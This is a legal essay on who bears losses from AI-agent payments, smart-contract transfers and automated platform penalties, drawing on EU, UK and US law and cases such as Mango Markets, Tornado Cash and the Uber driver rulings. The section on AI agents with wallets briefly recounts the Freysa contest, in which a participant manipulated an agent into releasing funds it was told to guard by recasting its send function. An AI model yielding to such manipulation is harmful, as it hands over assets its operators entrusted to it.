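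Automatic purchases also fit poorly with the directive's security checks. For most online payments, the bank must verify the customer with a check tied to the exact amount and recipient, but an open mandate sets only a maximum price and perhaps a list of shops. Some payments are exempt, but whenever the bank doesn't require this check, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

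For some authorised card payments, the customer can also ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks if she didn't agree to an exact amount in advance and the final amount is more than she could reasonably have expected. This could help someone who told an agent to book "a cheap hotel" and was charged €700. It is less likely to help someone who set a limit of €750, because the bank will say she should have expected any price up to that.

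Britain's rules come from the same directive. The Treasury's consultation on payments by AI agents closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow reports that the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.

### What the card networks require

Visa, Mastercard and American Express have their own rules for chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment after a complaint. These rules mainly divide losses between the shop and the bank that issued the card.

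Payment networks normally classify a payment as started by either the customer or the shop. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains why a delayed purchase by an agent fits neither class. The customer isn't present to pass the identity checks required for a payment they start. A payment started by the shop must refer back to an earlier payment by the customer, but the agent may have chosen a shop the customer has never used.

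Visa now has rules specifically for agents. According to Chargeflow, the 24 October 2026 edition requires a registered agent provider to get the cardholder's consent, put an expiry date on the instructions and buy only within the cardholder's criteria. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. The cardholder is responsible for whatever the provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

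Visa hasn't explained how a bank should apply that last rule in a dispute. Its rulebook is an agreement among Visa, banks and payment companies, and cardholders don't sign it. A bank can put a similar clause in its contract with customers, but it can't take away their rights under Regulation E, Regulation Z or the EU directive.

Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a separate dispute category for agents, so the outcome depends heavily on how the cardholder describes the problem:

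| The cardholder's complaint | How the networks usually classify it | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't authorise this", after a purchase through a network's agent programme | Fraud | The bank that issued the card |
| "I didn't authorise this", after an agent entered card details at an ordinary checkout | Fraud | The shop, unless the cardholder completed an extra identity check |
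| "The agent bought the wrong thing" | A complaint about the goods | The shop, unless it can show that the order matched the mandate and its own listing |

The last row seems hard on shops, which may have sold exactly what the agent ordered. A shop that keeps the mandate and the order has a good chance of winning, but it has to contest the claim. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses among shops, banks and agent companies as largely unresolved, except in cases of straightforward fraud.

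American Express went further in April 2026 by promising to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. The company did not say in its announcement who would bear the cost if a shop was involved.

OpenAI has avoided part of the problem with the ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched for some American subscribers in November 2026. According to Chargeflow, the user approves every purchase with a biometric check and must approve it again if an important detail changes. This makes a dispute over permission much less likely, but the agent cannot buy anything when the user is unavailable to approve it. OpenAI's terms say that it does not decide or pay for refunds unless the law requires it to.

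All of these arrangements depend on a bank or card company that can refund a payment or take it back from the shop. Cryptocurrency payments usually have no chargebacks, so the recipient can keep the money unless they agree to return it or a court can make them.

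## How smart contracts take effect without a court

A bank can reverse a card payment because it keeps the record of who has what. On a blockchain, thousands of computers keep matching copies of the record and change it only when a transaction satisfies the network's rules. Smart contracts run on the same computers, so anyone who objects to a transfer they make must try to get the assets back afterwards.

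### From signature to finality

Suppose Tomas wants to send a friend one ether, the currency of Ethereum, the main network for smart contracts. The payment goes through five steps:

1. Tomas's wallet software writes a transaction with the friend's address, the amount, a serial number and the fee he will pay.
2. The software signs it with his private key, a secret number that matches his own address.
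3. Computers on the network check that the signature fits the address, that the serial number is the next in order and that the address holds enough ether.
4. A validator, someone who has put up ether as a deposit in return for a role in updating the record, adds the transaction to a new block. If the transaction uses a smart contract, the computers all run the program and compare results.
5. Other validators vote for the block. It normally becomes final after about 15 minutes. Replacing it would then require validators holding at least a third of all the deposits to break the rules and forfeit ether.

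As with a signed mandate, a valid signature proves only that someone used Tomas's key. The network doesn't check authority, capacity or consent, which a court would ask about. It processes the transaction in the same way if a thief, a nine-year-old or a dismissed finance director signs with a valid key, and it can't detect that a key's owner signed at gunpoint.

The recipient doesn't have to consent either. Judge Don Willett noted in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that people can receive digital assets without knowing it, which could expose them to liability if the assets come from a sanctioned source.

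Some wallets are smart contracts and apply further checks. A company can set up a wallet that requires two directors' keys, or one that pays out no more than $5,000 a day. Such a limit applies to everyone, unlike a private limit on a buyer's authority. But the wallet checks only keys and numbers, so it will still pay if an unauthorized person uses both directors' keys.

A final transfer on the network also doesn't determine who legally owns the assets. English law treats crypto-tokens as property, and a 2025 act confirmed that they can be property even though they don't fit the traditional categories. A thief with Tomas's key therefore controls his ether but isn't its rightful owner. Tomas can sue if he can identify the thief.

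### A loan that strangers can liquidate

Smart contracts can also give strangers a power over someone's assets. Tomas deposits ten ether, worth $2,000 each, in a lending program and borrows $15,000 in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The program has no idea who he is and can't sue him, so it relies on the collateral. It counts 80% of the collateral's value and divides that by the debt:

20,000 × 0.8 / 15,000 = 1.07

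The loan is safe while the ratio is at least 1, which it is when ether costs $1,875 or more. If ether falls to $1,800, the ratio drops to 0.96. Anyone may then repay half of the debt, $7,500, and take collateral worth that amount plus a 5% bonus, a total of $7,875 or 4.375 ether.

| | Ether at $2,000 | Ether at $1,800 | After the liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | $20,000 | $18,000 | $10,125 |
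| Debt | $15,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Safety ratio | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Collateral minus debt | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,625 |

The liquidation makes the loan safe again and costs Tomas $375, which goes to whoever carried it out. That bonus gives people a reason to watch for risky loans and pay the network's fees. Programs do most of this work, and an AI agent can do it as well as any other program. The network doesn't check whether a person or an AI agent sent the transaction.

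Tomas put his ether under a program that allowed this sale on conditions he could have read beforehand, though he didn't agree to this particular sale or know who would make it. In Hohfeld's terms, he gave strangers the power to sell it and accepted the matching liability. A mortgage works similarly, except that the power to sell the house normally belongs to one known lender.

If a company runs the program and Tomas has accepted its terms, he has consented by ordinary contract. If nobody runs the program, the other party is harder to identify. The best candidates may be the people whose deposits he borrowed. But his permission matters even without a contract. Someone who leaves a bicycle outside with a sign inviting anyone to take it for £20 can't complain of theft when a stranger pays and rides away.

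That permission still has limits. The program gets the price of ether from an outside data feed, which can be wrong. In November 2020, a brief jump in the price of one digital currency on a single exchange led to liquidations worth more than $80 million on Compound, a lending platform. If Tomas's feed reports $1,800 while ether trades everywhere else at $2,000, the program will let a stranger take his collateral. He agreed to that only if he accepted liquidation at whatever price the feed reported, rather than at the market price.

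### When code is a contract

The Law Commission concluded in *Smart Legal Contracts*, its 2021 advice to the British government, that the existing law of England and Wales could, without a new statute, deal with contracts that use code. UNCITRAL's model law likewise accepts terms written in code.

The Law Commission distinguished three kinds of smart contract. People may write a contract in ordinary language and use code only to perform it, as when an insurer's program pays a claim after a flight delay. They may also split the terms between ordinary language and code, or put all the terms in code. Each kind must meet the usual requirements for a contract, including an agreement and an intention to create legal relations. The third kind is the hardest to prove, because two people can use the same program without either meaning to make a legally binding promise.

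The Law Commission proposed interpreting terms in code by what a reasonable person who understands code would take them to mean, not by what the program did when it ran. In Tomas's case, such a person would see that the program uses the feed's price without checking it against anything else, which helps the stranger. A written user guide promising liquidation "at the market price" would help Tomas. The Law Commission therefore advised parties to state whether the code or the written terms prevail if they conflict.

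A court that finds a transfer invalid can't delete it from the blockchain, but it can order the recipient to send the assets back in a second transaction.

### Whether using code means accepting whatever it allows

People who say that "code is law" go further and hold that everyone who uses a program accepts every result it permits, including those that its designers and other users never imagined. This view offers certainty, because a judge can't undo a trade based on what he or she thinks the parties meant. It also favors people who find and exploit flaws in other people's programs.

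The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, was an almost ideal test of the idea. DAO stands for decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. In 2016 thousands of investors put ether into the fund, whose website stated that the code set the terms and overrode any other description. That June, someone used a flaw in the code to remove about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. In an anonymous open letter, someone claiming to be the person responsible said the ether was a legitimate reward under those terms.

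The fund's program kept the ether in a holding area for several weeks, which gave other people time to act. On 20 July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether, without the attacker's signature, to a program from which investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept running the old version of the record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

The principle that "code is law" gives no reason to prefer the attacker's withdrawal to its reversal, or the reversal to the withdrawal. The attacker relied on the fund's program, but that program ran on a network whose operators could always install different software. If using a system means accepting everything it makes possible, then the attacker accepted the reversal just as the investors accepted the withdrawal.

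The Law Commission's test would have given the investors a better argument. A reader who understood code would have seen that the withdrawal function was meant to pay people their own share. An unusually careful reader might also have noticed the flaw. A court would have had to decide which reader was the reasonable one, but no court ever ruled on the attacker's claim.

#### Mango Markets

Courts have since considered the argument in criminal cases. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange. He traded with himself and bought the exchange's own token, MNGO, on other platforms to push up its price. The exchange's program then let him borrow against his inflated holdings, and he did not intend to repay. He called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and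 wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications).

Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, because Mango had no terms of service and didn't make users promise to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge wrote. He also found that Eisenberg hadn't lied about the value of his collateral, because the program measured it automatically.

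In an appeal document of 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay. They added that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also pointed out that people could change or pause the program, as they did after Eisenberg's trades, and compared it to the software banks use to approve loans. The comparison seems right, because few people would say that a borrower who tricks a bank's software has deceived nobody.

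Even Subramanian did not accept that the platform's code made everything Eisenberg did lawful. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), he judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, and did not treat the code as relevant to it. Accepting one exchange's program does not give a borrower permission from traders elsewhere.

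#### Other prosecutions

A second acquittal followed on 16 November 2026, when Judge Jessica Clarke cleared the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, a year after a jury had failed to agree on a verdict. Prosecutors said the brothers had lured other traders' bots into a trap on Ethereum and made $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting a software bug. Clarke found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market whose rules banned such conduct. But she expressly left open whether the brothers' conduct was right or broke other criminal laws.

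Defendants who take assets from crypto platforms are sometimes convicted. In October 2026, a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over more than $53 million taken from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

Neither acquittal decided who should have the money. A wire fraud conviction requires deception and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claim to recover assets may require neither, because a person can receive assets by mistake, or take them without permission, without deceiving anyone. Someone who exploits a program may therefore be innocent of fraud and still have to return the assets.

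### How a court recovered assets through Oasis

In 2023, the English High Court used a platform's technical control to recover stolen assets. A year earlier, a thief had taken about $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The thief later used Oasis, a platform for managing crypto loans, to put some of the proceeds into loan accounts, and switched on an optional feature that adjusted the loans automatically.

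Oasis's administrators had the keys to change the programs behind that feature. Oasis announced that the court had ordered it on 21 February 2023 to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. It used those keys, with help from a court-authorised third party, to move the assets to that party's wallet. The assets were worth around $225 million, although the loans against them reduced the net gain.

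On the "code is law" view, this recovery was as legitimate as the original theft, since the programs permitted both. Legally, the two are easy to tell apart, because the thief had only control, while Oasis also had a court order. If Oasis had moved a customer's assets on its own initiative because it suspected a theft, it would have needed another justification, such as a clause in its terms.

The recovery also worried some honest users, who had believed that only they could move their assets. Oasis said that the keys existed only to protect users if someone attacked the platform, and that it had not known they could be used this way until security researchers showed it how. Users who want to know whether a court could order another such recovery need to find out who can change the program, even if the platform advertises itself as decentralised.

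### Code that nobody controls

A court order of this kind needs someone to carry it out. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, has parts that nobody can change. It hides the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling many people's deposits. A user who deposits 100 ether receives a secret code and can later use it to withdraw the same amount to a new address with no visible link to the old one. Some people use it to keep donations or savings private, and North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen funds.

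Tornado Cash's developers could at first update its pool programs. In 2020 they permanently gave up that ability in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, and six users sued.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users in November 2024. The sanctions statute let the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program if nobody can alter it, remove it or keep others from using it. The sanctions hadn't stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their assets, because the pools kept running.

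The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts, which its regulations count as property. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. The appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or take it away. An unchangeable program has no operator who could make or accept an offer, so a user has "no party with which to contract". Someone who controls a smart contract can use it to make a contract with a user. The court also rejected the argument that the programs were services, because they were tools that people use to provide a service.

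The court's view that the developers revoked any offer to users by giving up control is questionable. Someone who builds a machine that nobody can switch off might equally have made an offer that they can't take back. In the English car park case, Lord Denning found an offer in the sign outside the entrance. It would be odd if the owner could have revoked that offer by throwing away the keys to the barrier.

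The court ruled out one party to whom the program's actions could be attributed, but did not name another. The program isn't anyone's legal agent, and nobody operates it. The person who makes a deposit is still responsible for it, as UNCITRAL's test would suggest, because that person uses the system for that purpose. The developers may be responsible for their own conduct, and US prosecutors separately charged two of them with money laundering. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation was an "entity" under the statute.

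The ruling probably doesn't help someone who deploys an AI agent, gives it a wallet and then deletes their copy of the key. The agent needs a server and a language model, and somebody usually pays for both and can cut them off. Even if nobody could, the agent would still be pursuing a goal its deployer gave it. A Tornado Cash pool does nothing until a user makes a deposit or a withdrawal, so the user is the obvious person to hold responsible. An AI agent that spends money by itself has no such user, which leaves the deployer as the person to hold responsible.

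### Votes that bind the losing side

Holders of a special token, rather than a single owner, control many of the smart contracts that people can still change. They vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. Mango Markets worked this way, according to the Justice Department, which noted that investors could buy and sell the voting tokens.

A vote can change only what the programs allow. Holders of TORN, the Tornado Cash token, could vote on new projects and some optional features but not on the pools. They also had to lock their tokens in another program before voting, and Willett records that most never did.

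Within those limits, the result of a vote takes effect for everyone. Suppose Tomas holds 2% of a lending program's tokens and votes against raising the liquidation bonus from 5% to 10%. If he loses, a stranger who liquidates his loan can take $8,250 of collateral for repaying $7,500. If the rules allowed such votes when he borrowed, he has arguably consented to the procedure, much as a club member accepts the club's rules for changing its fees. That argument is weaker if the change applies at once to existing loans and he has no time to repay. It is weaker still for borrowers who have no vote because they own no tokens.

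Company law also lets majorities bind minorities, but it gives the minority protections such as a right to sue over unfair treatment. A DAO without a legal form may have none of these. The Law Commission explained in a 2024 paper that some DAOs may count as partnerships or unincorporated associations, depending on how they are organised. In an English partnership, a majority of the partners can decide ordinary matters unless they have agreed otherwise, but changing the nature of the business requires everyone's consent. By default, the majority is counted by the number of partners rather than the tokens they hold. A vote can therefore change a program immediately and still breach the members' duties to each other. Some American states reduce this uncertainty by letting DAOs register as companies, as Wyoming has done since 2021.

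In 2022, token holders on a blockchain called Juno went much further and voted to take about three million tokens, then worth around $36 million, from one investor. They believed he had collected far more than his share when the network gave away its tokens. The validators installed software that moved the tokens without his signature, but it sent them to the wrong address because a programmer had pasted in the wrong string of characters. The investor said that the tokens belonged to his clients. Anyone who joins a network might expect votes on fees or software updates, but only a very broad idea of consent would cover confiscating one named person's holdings.

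Mango's token holders tried to bind outsiders as well. After Eisenberg's trades, they approved a deal in which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest, and the DAO agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation. The vote could perhaps waive the DAO's own claims, although a company behind Mango later sued him and argued that the deal was made under duress. The vote did not bind prosecutors, who charged him two months later.

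### AI agents with their own wallets

An AI agent can't own cryptocurrency, but it can hold a key, which is all the network requires for a transfer. In February 2026, a stranger asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had a wallet and a social media account, for a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. The agent sent about 52 million of the tokens that carried its name, nominally worth at least $250,000. Its developer said the agent had restarted and lost its record of what it held.

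The network carried out the transfer because the signature was valid. Since the agent is a tool, the payment and the mistake were probably its developer's in law. English courts can set aside a gift if the giver made a serious enough mistake about it. To find that mistake, a court would have to look at what the developer meant the agent to do, much as the judges in *Quoine* looked at what a programmer had in mind. The developer has a good case for setting the gift aside if they meant the agent to give away small sums, but a poor one if they told it to be as generous as it liked.

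Recovery would also depend on what the stranger did next. Someone who spends a mistaken payment in good faith often doesn't have to repay what they spent, but a recipient who asks for $300, receives $250,000 and rushes to sell before anyone notices will find it hard to claim good faith.

An almost identical transfer can be valid. In November 2024 the makers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it a wallet, told it never to release the money and charged people to send it messages. The prize was the contents of the wallet, about $47,000. The winner got Freysa to treat its function for sending money as one for accepting it. Freysa's error was at least as bad as Lobstar Wilde's, but the organisers had invited people to trick it, so the winner was entitled to the money.

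Lobstar Wilde's developer could have avoided the loss by using a wallet program that capped each payment. The network would then have rejected the transfer, whatever error the agent had made.

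## When a company's automated penalty is effective

A company that controls its users' accounts can enforce its decisions without a court or a blockchain. Suppose Ines drives in Lyon for a ride-hailing app. One Friday the company's software calculates that she has been taking detours to raise her fares, so it blocks her account and withholds €180 of her earnings. She can't work that evening, and nobody at the company knows about the penalty yet.

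Ines could argue that the company had no right to impose the penalty under her contract or any statute, or that it had the right but broke the law by leaving the decision to software. If either argument succeeds, a court still has to decide what to do about a penalty that has already cost her money.

### Where the power comes from

A public body needs a statute to penalise people, but the company's power over Ines comes almost entirely from the terms she accepted. If those terms allow it to suspend drivers for suspected fraud but don't mention withholding fares, programming its payment system to deduct them doesn't give it the right to do so. Quoine similarly reversed B2C2's trades without a contractual right to do so.

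Some penalties are unenforceable even if the contract provides for them. English courts won't enforce a charge for breaching a contract if the charge is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the party imposing it. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who had stayed almost an hour too long in a free car park, partly because the charge kept spaces available for other shoppers. A platform that took £85 for every cancelled trip would need a comparable reason.

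Wages have stronger protection. In Great Britain, an employer can deduct money from a worker's pay only if a statute, the worker's contract or the worker's earlier written consent allows it. This rule also covers Uber's British drivers, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that they were workers.

### When software may decide alone

In the EU, a company with a contractual right to suspend someone must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The relevant rule is in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, and a court would apply it to Ines in four steps:

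1. The court asks whether the decision was "based solely on automated processing". Nobody at the company looked at Ines's case, so it was.
2. The decision must have a legal effect, such as ending a contract, or affect her in a similarly significant way. Losing one evening's work might not be enough, but losing her income for several weeks almost certainly would be.
3. The company can rely on three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for making or performing a contract with her, EU or national law may authorise it and protect her interests, or she may have given explicit consent.
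4. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must provide safeguards. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the minimum as the right to have a human intervene, to give one's side of the story and to contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The contract exception is narrow. The company needs some way to deal with fraud, but it doesn't need to let software act alone, because an employee could check the trips first. Consent is also hard to prove, since a box that Ines ticked when she joined is unlikely to count as explicit consent to automated penalties, especially if refusing meant giving up the work.

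Article 22 protects only human beings, so a company that sells through an online marketplace can't use it. The EU's Digital Services Act may help the company instead. The act requires most online platforms to give reasons for suspending an account and to disclose any use of automation. They must also let the user complain, and they can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. If the complaint shows that the suspension was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

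### When a score is already a decision

Many companies buy a score and make the final decision themselves. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the seller of the score could avoid article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said its customers made the decisions.

The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judge's description of lending, in which a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. Otherwise OQ would have struggled to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, claimed it hadn't decided anything. The court also treated article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if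 nobody has objected.

Suppose a marketplace buys fraud scores and suspends almost every seller who scores above 90. The scoring company may then be making the decisions, even though a marketplace employee carries out each suspension. The court didn't specify how heavily a company must rely on a score for this to be so. A high rate of agreement with the scores isn't enough to show it, because an employee who examined each case properly would often agree with an accurate score. It would help to know whether the employee considered anything besides the score.

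CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) announces the court's ruling on the explanation people can demand of an automated credit assessment, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had turned down a customer because of that company's automated assessment. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

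Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, clearly enough for the customer to understand and challenge the result. It didn't have to disclose its algorithm, and a page of formulas would not have been enough. Showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be one acceptable method. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

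Telling Ines that "our system detected irregular activity" would not meet this standard. She would need to know which trips the software had counted as detours and what it had compared them with. She could then point out that the bridge on the direct route was closed that week.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The best-known European rulings on automated dismissal are three linked judgments by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023. Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola had asked for their personal data and information about how the companies' software made decisions about them.

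In one of the cases, Uber had permanently deactivated drivers for alleged fraud. Its software had flagged them, but Uber said employees made the final decision. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, when Uber said its "Operational Risk team" decided whether to end a driver's access (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

The appeal court disagreed. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it could not show that this work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* quotes the court. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber breached article 22 in three of the drivers' cases.

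Uber lost largely for lack of proof. It might have won with case notes showing that its staff had checked the journeys, considered innocent explanations and sometimes cleared a driver, but the names of two employees on a file don't prove any of that.

The other two judgments concerned less visible penalties for drivers. WageIndicator describes requests for Ola's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" and for information on how it allocated journeys. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions, along with some of Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares. A driver with a bad score may get fewer or worse trips without ever receiving a notice to appeal against. Ola had also deducted money from drivers' earnings automatically, and the lower court had held in 2021 that such deductions came under article 22.

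A Dutch foundation takes this argument further in a new lawsuit, set out in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. It alleges that Uber's software breaches article 22 whenever it sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these claims. Because the loss on one badly paid trip is small, the foundation needs the court to consider the combined effect of thousands of decisions.

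### Undoing a penalty

The Amsterdam drivers mostly won access to information, as Metikoš (2023) notes in a commentary on the three judgments. Even that was hard to enforce. The district court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not properly explaining its decisions to two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported them. The penalty would grow by €4,000 for each further day of delay.

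The GDPR does not specify whether a decision made in breach of article 22 is void. It gives people the right to go to court and claim compensation, and it lets regulators issue orders and fines. Whether Ines's suspension ever had legal effect therefore depends partly on national law. In the Netherlands, for example, a legal act that breaks a mandatory statutory rule is generally void.

In a separate case in 2021, a Dutch court ordered Uber to reverse the automated dismissals of six drivers and gave it a week to restore their accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). International Employment Lawyer describes the order as a default judgment, which courts give when a defendant fails to respond, and Uber said it would contest it. The order shows that reinstatement is possible, but it is weak authority because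 the judge had heard only from the drivers.

Reinstatement also doesn't replace lost income. If Ines was off the app for three weeks and normally earns €700 a week, she has lost €2,100 as well as the €180. The company could argue that an employee who looked at her trips would have suspended her anyway. That should defeat most of her claim if she did overcharge passengers. If the bridge was closed, a competent reviewer would have cleared her, and the company should pay. The company can also make a new decision with proper human review, but that shouldn't justify the weeks she was suspended without that review.

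Regulators can make breaches much more expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about €825 million for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, took part in the case and explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the ruling covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. A suspension can therefore be significant enough for article 22 to apply even if the driver later gets the account back.

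Uber is appealing the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The drivers receive none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them.

### Requiring a human decision

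The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for people who work through apps. The European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, partly to make automated management more transparent, fair and accountable, according to the Council of the EU's *Voorstel voor een richtlijn van het Europees Parlement en de Raad*. Under the final 2024 version, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other equally harmful decision. This also applies to self-employed drivers, and the company can't avoid it through a contract or the driver's consent.

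The directive also requires the company to give written reasons for a suspension or a refusal to pay for work by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can ask for a review and should get a reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't.

One drawback is that urgent penalties may be delayed. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that a driver is drunk, the company should block the driver's account at once, so it needs someone on duty with the authority to do that. A large platform can easily afford this, but a small one may find it harder.

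EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Directives bind governments, so if France missed the deadline, Ines normally couldn't enforce this one directly against a private company. French courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the French state.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing its prohibition with a list of conditions under which companies can automate decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that a company could then rely on software alone even if a human could have made the same decision. People challenging a penalty would lose their best answer to the argument that automation is necessary for a contract. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights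 groups, criticised the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in which national governments appeared to have dropped the proposal.

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to agree on its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Companies have to follow the existing article 22 until the Council and Parliament adopt a final text.

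### Britain's looser rules

Britain has already relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can generally let software make significant decisions about people even if none of the three exceptions applies. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. If Ines worked in Leeds, the company could usually let the app suspend her automatically, as long as it told her about the decision and let her respond, contest it and get a human to intervene.

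The safeguards apply only if nobody had "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The statute does not define that phrase precisely, but according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, one factor that must be considered is how far the decision was reached by profiling. A British company that has an employee approve every suspension after a two-second look therefore risks losing the same argument Uber lost in Amsterdam.

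Under the Platform Work Directive, Ines keeps her account until a person decides to suspend her, whereas under the British rules she loses it first and then has to ask for a person to intervene. The British rules work badly for people who don't know they can ask. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

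### Switching off someone's car

The United States has no general equivalent of article 22. Some cities and states protect particular groups. Seattle, for example, requires app companies to give workers 14 days' notice of most deactivations. When a company disables goods remotely, American courts mostly ask whether it had a right to do so and care much less whether a person or a program sent the command.

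Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a lender with a security interest in goods can repossess them after a default without going to court, if it does so without a "breach of the peace". It can also disable business equipment without removing it. The code has no similar provision for consumer goods, so a lender that wants to disable a family's car has to rely on the loan contract and other state law.

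Repossession agents usually breach the peace if they use force or continue after the owner objects in person. This rule gives borrowers little protection when a lender disables a car remotely, because they find out only when the car won't start and have nobody there to object to.

Some states have therefore added rules for these devices. In California, a dealer that finances its own used-car sales must give a final warning at least 48 hours before disabling a car, and the buyer must be able to start the car in an emergency during the first 24 hours after it is disabled. Such rules also give borrowers time to correct mistakes. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued the car-loan company USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times.

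A borrower can claim compensation for an unlawful repossession. For consumer goods, the code sets a minimum of the total finance charge plus 10% of the amount borrowed, even if the borrower can't prove any loss. On a $12,000 loan with $3,000 in finance charges, the minimum is $4,200. The borrower would first have to persuade the court that disabling the car amounted to repossessing it.

A manufacturer has a much weaker case for disabling a product if the customer has paid in full, because it has no security interest left to enforce. Unless the contract gives the manufacturer another right to disable the product, the customer might sue for trespass to chattels, since preventing a car from starting, for example, causes the harm that claim requires.

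Disputes over software led to similar restrictions. In 1990 the software supplier Logisticon remotely disabled programs that ran the cosmetics company Revlon's warehouses over a payment dispute. Revlon couldn't ship goods from those warehouses for about three days. It sued, and the companies settled. Virginia's statute on software licences now bans this kind of electronic self-help when a supplier cancels a licence for mass-market software. For other licences, the customer must have separately agreed to electronic self-help, and the supplier must give at least 15 days' notice.

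### How often reviewers overturn machines

Critics of mandatory human review argue that it is a formality because employees will approve whatever the software recommends. There is some support for this from Poland, where job centres began using a program in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only about 0.6% of cases.

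Reviewers overturn far more decisions when the people affected complain. In spring 2020, YouTube relied more on software because the pandemic kept many of its moderators away from work. It removed about 11 million videos in three months. Users appealed roughly 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed about half of those. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean half of all the removals were wrong. But fewer than 3% of the removals led to an appeal, and some of the other videos probably deserved to be restored too.

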